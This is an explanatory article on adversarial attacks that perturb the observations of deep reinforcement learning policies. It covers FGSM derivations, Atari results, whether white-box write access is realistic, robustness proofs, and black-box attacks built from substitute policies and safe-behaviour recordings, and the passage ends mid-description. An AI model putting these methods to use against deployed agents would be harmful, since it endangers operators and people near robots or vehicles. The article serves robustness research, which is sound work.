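# How realistic is the attacker who reads a policy's weights and alters every observation?

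## What the attacker is assumed to know and control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, that scores the result. The rewards of one episode (a game, a drive, a fixed number of steps) add up to the return. The agent's policy is the function that maps an observation to an action. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts its weights, which usually stay fixed once the agent is in use.

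Someone who knows a neural network that classifies images can make it assign a wrong label with high confidence by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In 2017 two groups showed the same effect in policies that play video games, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. Much of it uses one threat model, meaning a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In this model, the attacker knows the policy's weights and can slightly change every observation before the policy acts on it.

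### The attack in one line

Write o_t for the observation tensor at time step t, the array of numbers (pixels, joint angles, speeds) that the policy receives, and π for the policy. Left alone, the agent takes the action a_t = π(o_t). Under attack it takes

a_t = π(o_t + δ_t), with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation δ_t is an array of the same shape as o_t. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a chosen norm. Most papers use the maximum norm, under which no entry may change by more than ε. If the policy chooses at random among actions, π gives the probabilities and a_t is sampled from them.

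The attacker can alter only the policy's observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting its standard formal treatment, in which the policy acts on the altered observation while the environment changes according to its true state. Its example is a car that plans its route by GPS. Wrong coordinates do not move the car, but a policy that doesn't account for the error may steer it into a wall.

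The agent and its environment form a closed loop. Each action changes the next observation, so errors can grow or be corrected. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that a perturbation matters only if it changes the action. When it does, the agent reaches a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the attacker continues from there.

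Without a budget the problem becomes trivial, because the attacker could replace the observation with anything. Zhang and colleagues show how much damage this can do in a toy environment with three states. An attacker who may pass one state off as another cuts the best ordinary policy's total reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores its observations. They also prove that the loss in expected return is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause. The constant depends on the discount factor, the number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. At the common value of 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single reward, so this upper limit is informative only if no permitted perturbation shifts more than about one per cent of the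 probability between actions. Even so, the limit depends on the property of the policy that matters, how sharply its actions change within a distance ε of a normal observation.

### Four powers in one assumption

The formula does not show how much the attacker must be able to do. To choose a good δ_t, the attacker needs knowledge of π. Most of these papers assume white-box access, which means the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most query the policy or watch it act. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) noted in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that developers generally keep trained models private to avoid easy attacks.

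The attacker must read both the weights and each observation as it arrives, because δ_t depends on o_t. These are separate powers, since *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes an attacker who can intercept the agent's observations but has neither its weights nor its training environment.

The attacker must then replace o_t with o_t + δ_t. This requires write access, the ability to change an observation after a sensor has produced it and before the policy reads it. Write access is a stronger assumption than read access, since someone who taps a video feed can watch it without being able to alter it. Xiao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could get write access through malicious code in the software that processes a camera's pictures or in the simulator that renders the scene, or by interfering with a wireless link between a robot and the computer that controls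 it. Their table of attacks lists the standard white-box attack on observations as fast enough for real time but not physically realisable.

Finally, the attacker is assumed to be fast enough to alter every frame. An Atari game, the usual test bed, runs at 60 frames a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds between frames. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, subtracted the time the agent needs to respond and found about 16 milliseconds left for the attacker. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the gradient attack that needs the least computation, took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds in the game Pong, so it fits easily. Stronger methods repeat the gradient step. According to Schott and colleagues, the usual iterative attacks need tens to hundreds of passes through the network, and the most exact ones need thousands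 or more. At 1.3 milliseconds a step, a hundred steps would take nearly eight frames. Claims that an attack is "real-time" also need checking. Xiao and colleagues used the term for an attack that first averages gradients over a run of frames, but Tekgul and Marchal later measured five to seven seconds for its computation.

In an early experiment, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested how often an attacker must alter observations and how often it must compute a new perturbation. They attacked a Pong agent with ε = 0.001. When they perturbed only every tenth frame and left the others clean, the attack did little. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, the attack worked as well as when they computed one for every frame. The attacker could therefore compute slowly, provided it altered every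 observation. Choosing the right frames partly made up for altering fewer of them. Kos and Song perturbed only the frames in which the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high, about 120 per episode, and did far more damage than with a similar number of evenly spaced frames. This attacker alters fewer frames but needs access to the estimate, which is internal to the agent.

An attacker with white-box access, and with write access at every time step, will be called the full-access attacker from here on.

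### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and the easiest way into it is a model with no hidden layers. Let the output be a weighted sum of the inputs, g(x) = w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from moving every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

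η = ε sign(w).

The output then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the increase is εmn. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the budget per input stays the same.

The Atari policies discussed below take n = 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 inputs. With ε = 0.001, an attacker who knows the weights could shift the output of a linear model of that size by about 28m, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each input moved randomly up or down by 0.001, and the weights were of similar size, the typical shift would be 0.001 × √28,224 × m, or about 0.17m, which is 168 times smaller. Kos and Song found this kind of gap in practice. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected their Pong agent, whereas FGSM succeeded at far lower levels.

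For a linear classifier with two classes, the method does as much harm as any perturbation within the budget can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

A deep network is not linear, so FGSM treats it as if it were, close to the current input. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training makes small, for weights θ, input x and correct answer y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and this gradient takes over the role of w:

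η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The computation takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. Training uses the same two passes, but it differentiates with respect to the weights and reduces the loss.

It is clearer how to compute FGSM than why such a crude approximation works. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are almost linear around a typical input, and that this is the main cause of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that premise by computing exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another. An image and its FGSM counterpart turned out to lie on different pieces, with more switches along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools the networks, but the linear argument is better read as a derivation of the method than as a description of what happens inside a deep policy.

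A policy also raises a difficulty that a classifier does not, because nobody has labelled the correct action for each frame. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round this by assuming that the policy plays well and treating its own favourite action, a*, as the correct one. The loss is then −log π(a* | o_t), and the perturbation is

δ_t = ε sign(∇ₒ [−log π(a* | o_t)]).

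The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the probability of the policy's top-ranked action. Attacking a policy trained by deep Q-learning (DQN) takes one more step. Such a network estimates the future return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Tiny changes to the input almost never change which action has the highest estimate, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the estimates into probabilities with a softmax function to compute the attack, but did not change how the agent chose its actions.

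FGSM used in this way pushes the policy off its preferred action at the current step, without regard to which action replaces it or what happens later in the game. A full-access attacker who planned ahead could do at least as much harm, so FGSM results give a lower bound on the damage possible at a given ε.

### The first results

Huang and colleagues used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The input was the last four frames, converted to brightness values, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and scaled to between 0 and 1. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten games.

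In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001, a thousandth of the range from black to white, cut the return by half or more. The return fell in every game and for every algorithm, but it fell most for DQN policies, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed from a different policy trained on the same game also reduced the return, but by less.

The attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Instead of changing all 28,224 values by 0.001, a total of about 28, it can turn about 28 pixels from black to white. At equal ε, this did the most harm of the attacks tested. In one Pong frame, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point. A person would notice the fake ball, so this attack lacks the invisibility that made the smaller changes striking.

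The samples are small, and some pairings had only one policy good enough to test, so the figures are a poor guide to exact rates. But the basic finding has held up. Kos and Song reached it independently at the same workshop, with A3C on Pong. Four years later, Tekgul and Marchal trained their own agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Their DQN agent won every point in Pong when not attacked (a score of +21) and lost every point under FGSM at ε = 0.01 (−21).

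### Where the attacker has to write

A change of 0.001 in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is too small for an ordinary digital image to store. Such an image stores brightness in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If an attacker raises a pixel at level 100 by 0.001, its value goes from 0.3922 to 0.3932, which corresponds to level 100.26. Rounding to the nearest level returns the pixel to 100 and erases the attack.

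Huang and colleagues reported that the perturbed frames are identical to the originals when converted to 8 bits, as a sign of how little the attack needs to change. This also limits where the attack can happen. A change of 0.001 is too small for 8-bit formats to represent, so an attacker cannot deliver it by editing the stored picture or the 8-bit video stream, or by altering the screen that an 8-bit camera is filming. The change can exist only in the agent's own software, after the code has turned whole-number brightness levels into decimal fractions and before the first layer of the network receives them. An attacker limited to changes this small therefore needs write access to the working memory of the program that runs the policy.

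Larger changes survive rounding. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, so our pixel would go from 100 to 103. At that size, all the attacks that Tekgul and Marchal compared, including FGSM, destroyed the performance of every agent except one playing Freeway. The best-known picture in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper shows invisible noise fooling an image classifier, with a perturbation equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. So 8-bit storage is not a general defence, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 could in principle work on the video stream.

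Even at the larger budget, FGSM needs more than access to the observation stream. The policy reads four frames at once, and FGSM computes a perturbation for all four after the newest has arrived. By then the older frames are already in the agent's memory, either unperturbed or with earlier perturbations, so the attacker has to overwrite them to apply the attack as computed. Tekgul and Marchal consider this assumption too strong for a realistic setting. *CopyCAT*, a paper on attacks computed in advance, likewise lets its attacker change only the incoming observation, not what the agent has stored.

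Attacks on observations are nevertheless among the most studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, according to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper describes an attacker who can access the observation channel directly or infer what passes through it. Schott and colleagues call the white-box case, in which the attacker knows everything about the policy, idealised. They value it mainly as a test, because a policy that withstands such an attacker should also withstand much else.

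These different reasons for studying the same attack raise two questions. Should the operator of a robot, a vehicle or a software agent plan for the full-access attacker? If no such attacker ever appears, does the attack still measure something worth knowing about a policy?

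## Arguments for and against the assumption

The full-access attacker is still a standard choice. Two 2026 papers, *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* and the benchmark *ARB4WM*, use it against agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of their surroundings. *ARB4WM* also gives the attacker access to the model's internal representations. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* justifies the choice on the grounds that a worst case helps researchers understand robustness. This supports using the attacker for measurement, but it doesn't address whether anyone could mount the attack.

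Most objections to the assumption are about the attacker's ability to alter observations, while the best-known argument for it is about knowledge of the weights. Someone can accept both and conclude that an operator should expect an attacker to know the policy but not to alter its observations.

### What an outsider can change

Someone who meets an agent in the world can affect its observations only by acting there. A pedestrian or another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, which then show up in other traders' market data, but can't edit a third party's orders. If real attackers are outsiders like these, and no physical action produces the perturbation δ_t that the attack requires, the full-access attacker does not describe them. Because outsiders are limited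 in this way, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses a different threat model, in which the attacker controls an opponent's body in simulated games.

The conclusion follows only for attackers who stay outside the system. Gleave and colleagues wrote that an attacker cannot "usually" modify the input directly, and someone who has broken into the car's computer or the company that supplies the market data is an exception. Papers that assume write access tend not to explain how the attacker got it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say openly that they study how to choose a perturbation once the attacker can inject one, and set aside how the attacker gains that ability. Borrowing from computer security, they compare an attacker who reads and alters observations to a man in the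 middle, who intercepts messages between two parties and changes them on the way. They compare an attacker who alters observations without reading them to someone who spoofs a sensor, for example by sending false GPS signals.

Spoofing complicates the premise because it lets an outsider change the sensor reading itself through a physical action. How much control it gives depends on the sensor. A position fix is two or three numbers, so a successful spoofer controls nearly all of it. A camera image is thousands of numbers, and a lamp or projector can't set each one separately. The argument that an outsider lacks full control is therefore strong for policies that use camera images, which most of the early attacks targeted, and weaker for policies that rely on a few readings.

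### Easier ways to do the same damage

An attacker who can rewrite an agent's inputs or memory can usually do something simpler than compute a perturbation, and one who wants to do damage will choose the simpler option. If both premises hold, few attackers who could perturb observations would do so.

Tekgul and Marchal note that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need adversarial perturbations, because they can wreck its performance directly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about pixels. The researchers had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and looked for ways to attack them. They point out that an attacker who can alter the pixels sent to a vision model in a cloud service can just as well send a different picture. They concluded that most relevant attackers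 can't make small changes to a model's input, and that attackers who can make them have no reason to stop at small ones.

The comparison with actions can be made exact using a result from Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* An attack on observations has the same effect as swapping the policy for another one. If the attacker shows the agent h(s) when the true state is s, the agent behaves as if its policy were

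π_h(· | s) = π(· | h(s)).

With a budget of ε, an observation attacker can make the agent follow only the policies π_h for which h(s) stays within ε of s. An attacker who controls the actions can make the agent follow any policy, including every π_h, so the worst return this attacker can cause is at least as bad. Attacking the actions also takes less work. An Atari policy chooses among at most 18 actions, so the action attacker replaces one number per step, while the observation attacker computes and inserts changes to 28,224 numbers.

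This shows which attack is more powerful, but not which one is available or safer for the attacker. An attacker may be able to reach the observations but not the actions, and may want a change so small that nobody notices it.

### The stop sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping and other obvious changes. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera. None of these attackers has to start from a given input and stay close to it.

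Researchers usually motivate small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it always stops the model from recognising the sign, whatever the light or angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers need a control system that copes with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it.

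The general argument against the assumption is that attackers prefer the easiest method that works. In every case that Gilmer and colleagues examined, a crude method was easier and more reliable than an imperceptible one, so defenders should not expect attackers to choose the latter.

A search through examples can't prove that no exception exists, and Gilmer and colleagues limited their claim to the time of writing. They also granted that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can last longer before someone stops it. Duration matters more for a policy than for an image classifier. One wrong label may be enough against a classifier, but an attack on an agent may have to run for thousands of steps, and it ends when an operator notices and switches the agent off.

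The stop-sign comparison also assumes that the attacker is physically present. Knocking over signs means going to each junction, while someone who had altered the software of a whole fleet could attack every car at once. But the previous objection applies to that attacker, because software that can edit a car's camera image may well be able to control its brakes. A small perturbation is the attacker's best option only if the attacker can write to the observations, cannot write to the actions, and has something to fear from detection.

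### Observations without actions

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats states, observations, actions and rewards as separate attack surfaces, any of which an attacker might control. Whether they are separate in a real system depends on how its components are connected.

In control engineering, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) classify attacks in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*. The system they consider is a physical process whose sensors send readings over a network to a controller, which sends commands back. A detector raises an alarm when the readings differ too much from its predictions. They rate an attacker on three scales: knowledge of the system (the process, the controller and the detector), the ability to read data, and the ability to alter or block it. They list sensor channels and command channels separately for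 both reading and altering. The table gives their main types of attack and, in the last row, where the full-access attacker would fall.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Data the attacker reads | Data the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | none | sensor readings or commands | none |
| Denial of service | none | none | blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | none | the channels to be replayed | the same channels |
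| Bias injection | limited | none | adds an offset that grows slowly to a fixed value |
| Zero-dynamics | exact model of the process | none | commands |
| Covert | process, controller and detector | all readings and commands | all readings and commands |
| Full-access attacker | the policy | every observation | every observation, within ε |

The full-access attacker is weaker than the covert one in two respects: it can't alter the commands, and it doesn't need to know how the process behaves. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume that their attacker knows the policy but not the dynamics of the environment. The full-access attacker is also unusual in needing detailed knowledge of the controller without altering the commands.

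An attacker who can write to the sensor channels and must avoid detection can use a replay attack, which requires no gradients. The attacker records normal sensor readings for a while and then plays them back, without needing any knowledge of the controller. Teixeira and colleagues pair replay with a physical attack that does the damage while the old readings hide it. They cite Stuxnet, malware that reportedly disrupted an industrial control system, as having worked this way in one of its modes.

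An attacker who can alter both sensor readings and actuator commands has even less reason to compute perturbations. Such an attacker can change the commands and subtract the effects from the readings. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that this covert attack is provably undetectable in the linear systems they study if the attacker has full knowledge. Most of the papers they review rule the attack out by assuming that the attacker reaches the sensors or the actuators, but not both. Anand and colleagues make the same assumption because it simplifies the analysis, but say it may not hold in all practical cases.

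The assumption that an attacker can alter a policy's observations but not its actions would hold in several kinds of system. A camera may send its pictures by radio to a controller that is wired to the motors, so an attacker within radio range can reach only the pictures. Engineers may design the motors to reject commands that lack a valid signature, but leave the sensor data unsigned. A trading agent might buy its market data from one company and send its orders to another over a secure line, so someone who breaks into the data company can alter what the agent sees but can't place orders in its name.

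Remote inference is a more doubtful example. The robot uploads pictures to a policy running on a server and receives actions over the same link, so an attacker on that link can alter the actions as easily as the pictures unless something protects only the actions.

Anand and colleagues also estimate an attack's likelihood from the resources it needs, so an attack that requires compromising fewer components counts as more likely. By this measure, a policy with a single camera is more exposed than the size of its input suggests, because all 28,224 numbers in the Atari case arrive through one channel. An attacker would have to compromise every sensor on a robot that reads its joint angles from sensors on separate links.

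An attacker who can write to a sensor channel can send any picture, so the only reason to stay within the perturbation budget ε is to avoid setting off an alarm. Tekgul and Marchal give this reason for their attacker, who keeps perturbations small to get past anomaly detectors and human observers. They also exclude swapping one video frame for another because they consider it easy to detect. The case for the full-access attacker as a real threat therefore depends on detectors that catch large changes and miss small ones.

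### Secret weights

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A system that relies on a secret design fails completely once the design leaks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the same principle to machine learning, arguing that a defence should assume an attacker who knows exactly how it works, because nobody can count on keeping the algorithm secret. If the weights are part of the design, anyone building a defence should therefore assume that the attacker has white-box access.

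Whether Kerckhoffs's principle supports assuming white-box access is open to dispute, because the principle allows one secret, the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with a secret block that serves as the key. The attacker may know the architecture and training data and may observe the outputs, but doesn't have access to the secret block. On this reading, a designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still deny the attacker white-box access.

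According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the owner of a legitimate secret must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it. A policy's weights meet neither condition well, so they make a poor key.

- **Replacement.** The policies that Gleave and colleagues attacked had taken between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps to train. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so new weights would mean a new round of validation. And new weights change the lock only partly, since Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one Atari policy also harmed others trained separately on the same game.
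- **Extraction.** An attacker may not need the weights themselves. As Andam and colleagues describe, someone who collects pairs of observations and actions can train a substitute policy to imitate the original, and compute perturbations on the substitute.

Keeping a policy's weights secret still makes an attack harder, though it shouldn't be the only defense. Evtimov and colleagues, who found that designers of deployed systems rely on secrecy, concede that gradients remain the most efficient way to find adversarial inputs and that an attacker who can only send queries needs many more attempts. Andam and colleagues call complete knowledge of deployed policies impractical for an attacker. Their claim is about what usually happens, so it is compatible with designing for the case where the weights leak.

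Kerckhoffs's principle concerns only what the enemy knows, so it gives no reason to assume that the enemy can also rewrite each observation. If anything, it supports signing the sensor data with a secret key, because the operator can replace the key in moments without retraining anything, and a well-designed signature does not reveal it. Someone who knows every weight of the policy but lacks the key can't alter the signed data without detection.

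Anand and colleagues warn that cryptographic methods such as signing can introduce delays and rounding errors, which can make a control system unstable. A signature also doesn't protect data after the computer has checked it. A perturbation of 0.001 is too small for an 8-bit image to store, so it can exist only after that check. An attacker who can insert one has bypassed the signature, but is also so close to the policy's output that it is hard to answer the argument that easier attacks would be available.

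### Why the worst case covers weaker attackers

The remaining argument for the assumption holds whether or not such an attacker exists. A policy that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands every weaker one, so testers don't have to predict which attackers it will face. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are popular in robustness research generally because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately.

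For observations, the argument can be turned into a proof. Zhang and colleagues call their model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ. They add, for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. An attacker is a function ν that picks a state ν(s) from B(s). The agent then draws its action from its policy π(· | ν(s)).

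Keep the policy π fixed, and let W_B(s) be the lowest expected return, starting from s, that any attacker allowed by B can cause. Zhang and colleagues prove that it satisfies

W_B(s) = min over u in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | u) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ W_B(s′)].

The attacker picks whichever state it may show that gives the lowest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted future return, assuming it keeps attacking in the same way. Any initial guess for W_B converges to the correct values when the right-hand side is applied repeatedly, so a computer can find the worst case exactly for a small problem.

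Now take two attackers, a weaker one limited to B₁ and a stronger one limited to B₂, where B₁(s) lies inside B₂(s) for every state s. The claim is that

W_B₂(s) ≤ W_B₁(s) for every s.

Let ν₁ be the most harmful attack that B₁ allows. Every state ν₁ shows is in B₁(s), and therefore in B₂(s), so the stronger attacker can also use ν₁. The worst return the stronger attacker can cause is therefore no higher than W_B₁(s), the return under ν₁. So a policy that earns at least v against every attack in B₂ also earns at least v against every attack in B₁.

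The result also covers weaker attackers. A smaller ε or access to fewer sensors shrinks B(s), the set of observations the attacker can present. An attacker who strikes only occasionally is covered because B(s) normally contains s itself, so the attacker can leave the observation unchanged. An attacker without the weights still uses some ν, which the minimum already takes into account, so robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues consider only attackers whose choice depends on the current state alone. In a finite problem this loses nothing, because with π fixed the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which remembering the past gives no advantage.

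Gilmer and colleagues propose checking experiments for what they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. If a paper reports that white-box attacks succeed less often than black-box ones, for example, the attack was badly run.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers a weaker attacker only if the stronger attacker could make all the same changes. Many crude, realistic changes fall outside that set. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes a difference a person will barely see, but wherever black meets white, it changes a pixel by the full range of 1, a hundred times a budget of 0.01. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed in view of a camera, changes pixels by the same amount wherever it puts white on black. A policy proven safe against all perturbations up to 0.01 has no guarantee against either.

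Raising the maximum-norm budget ε far enough to include patches also lets the attacker erase everything in the picture. A patch that turns black to white needs ε = 1, at which the attacker can show any picture. Even at ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, since no brightness between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. The camera then gives the agent no information, so the agent can do no better than if it acted blind.

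Gilmer and colleagues showed that a classifier can resist small changes to every pixel and still fail on other changes to the image. They tested the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Accuracy fell to zero when they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, and left the digit readable. They also drew a single line across the image at a random angle, without using the weights, and typically needed six tries to find one that caused an error.

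Some attacks fall outside the formal model. In a state-adversarial process, the attacker changes what the agent sees but never the true state. Someone who knocks over a stop sign or steps in front of a robot changes the true state. These people are weaker than the full-access attacker in the everyday sense, but they can do things it can't, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

Even when the attacker stays within the set B, experimenters rarely know which attack is the most harmful, and that is the attack the guarantee refers to. Sun and colleagues prove that the common step-by-step methods can miss it, because the strongest attacker may lead the agent into a trap over many steps. Among image classifiers, according to Gilmer and colleagues, later work had by 2018 shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard in general,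 so no known method does it efficiently for every network. A policy that survives one white-box attack may therefore still fail against a stronger one that B allows.

Defences can also reduce performance when nobody attacks. Many of those that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made more mistakes on ordinary images, which helps any attacker who waits for a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper and one of the inventors of FGSM, partly disagreed in it. He argued that the number of mistakes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, and that designers should weight performance with and without an attacker by how often they expect an attack.

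The weighing is simple to write down. Suppose a defence lowers the return by c when there is no attacker and raises it by g when there is one. If an attacker is present in a fraction p of episodes, the defence pays off on average when pg > (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (c + g).

For one defended image classifier, the defence was worthwhile only if attacks occurred more than 7.1% of the time. Few operators of robots or vehicles would expect to face a full-access attacker in one episode out of fourteen. But Zhang and colleagues found that in a number of their environments, policies trained for robustness did noticeably better even without an attack. In those environments, the defence is worth having however unlikely an attack is.

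Planning for the worst case also changes what counts as a good policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any other from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail when an attacker alters observations. A randomised policy sometimes beats every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best from every state, so the designer has to decide in which states to accept a lower return.

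### Presenting the work as machine learning

Gilmer and colleagues proposed that researchers who want to improve security start from a real system and describe what its attackers can do, ideally based on attacks that have already happened. They asked those who prefer to study small perturbations to give a reason other than security and to present the results as contributions to machine learning. They wrote that errors found by solving an optimisation problem "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible."

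Framing small perturbations as a security problem departs from the original purpose of studying them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. That mostly had not happened, as the best defences trained directly against the chosen norm and did not generalise to other threat models. *Position* (2025) argues that progress on the toy problem itself has also been slow, and that research on attacks has since moved to large language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

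For reinforcement learning, adopting the proposal would change a paper's claims more than its experiments. The same attack, at the same ε, would count as a measurement of how sharply a policy's actions change near ordinary observations. The paper would no longer need to explain who could tamper with the camera, but it would need evidence that this sharpness matters when nobody is attacking, for instance when a sensor is noisy or the light changes.

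## Simulation experiments that take powers away from the attacker

A policy that is robust to the full-access attacker is also robust to weaker ones. Ordinary policies lack this robustness, and the proof gives no estimate of how much harm a weaker attacker could do to them. Researchers have measured that harm, mostly in simulators, by letting the attacker alter observations but taking away its access to the weights, its time to compute, or its freedom to alter every observation at will.

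### Perturbations borrowed from another policy

An attacker without the weights can compute perturbations on a substitute policy. Huang and colleagues tested this with two kinds of attacker. The first knows the network's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and can train in the same game, but doesn't know the random initial weights. The second doesn't know the algorithm either, so it may use a policy trained by A3C to attack one trained by DQN. The researchers tried every such pairing of substitute and target among their best Atari policies.

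The attack did less damage when the attacker knew less, but even at the second level it cut the return substantially in most games, especially at larger ε. When the attacker could concentrate the change in a few pixels, knowing less barely reduced the damage in most combinations of game and algorithm. This may be because such an attack changes the content of the picture. For example, a fake ball should mislead any policy that follows the ball, whatever its weights.

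Both of these attackers could train in the game, which someone attacking a company's private system often couldn't do. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* removes that power too. Its attacker reads and alters the frames, and may overhear the agent's actions or rewards. If it overhears the actions, it trains an imitator, a network that predicts the agent's action from the frame. If it overhears only the rewards, it trains a network to predict future reward, and if it overhears neither, it trains one to predict the next frame. In four Atari games, the imitator did about as much damage as a substitute trained in the game. The other two networks generally did less damage, although predicting the next frame worked about as well in Breakout, where the next frame is fully predictable.

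For these attackers, repeating the gradient step worked no better than taking it once, probably because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to quirks of the substitute that the target didn't share. An attacker without the weights may therefore lose little by having time for only one step.

### Recordings of safe behaviour

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, below a limit. The cost usually counts the steps on which the agent breaks a safety rule. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested how much an attacker can do to such a policy with recordings alone. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in, but no weights and no queries. From these it trains three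 networks:

- a substitute policy, π_s;
- a dynamics model, f, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action;
- a constraint model, ĉ, which learns to tell the observations in the safe recordings from those that the substitute reaches while it practises, and gives the latter higher scores.

At each step the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises

ĉ(f(o_t, π_s(o_t + δ_t))), with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε.

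The substitute picks an action from the altered observation. The dynamics model then predicts the result of taking that action from the true observation, and the constraint model scores how far that result departs from the safe recordings. Because the attacker has all three networks, they can compute the gradient of this score and adjust the altered observation in 25 small steps to raise it. The real policy receives only the final altered observation.

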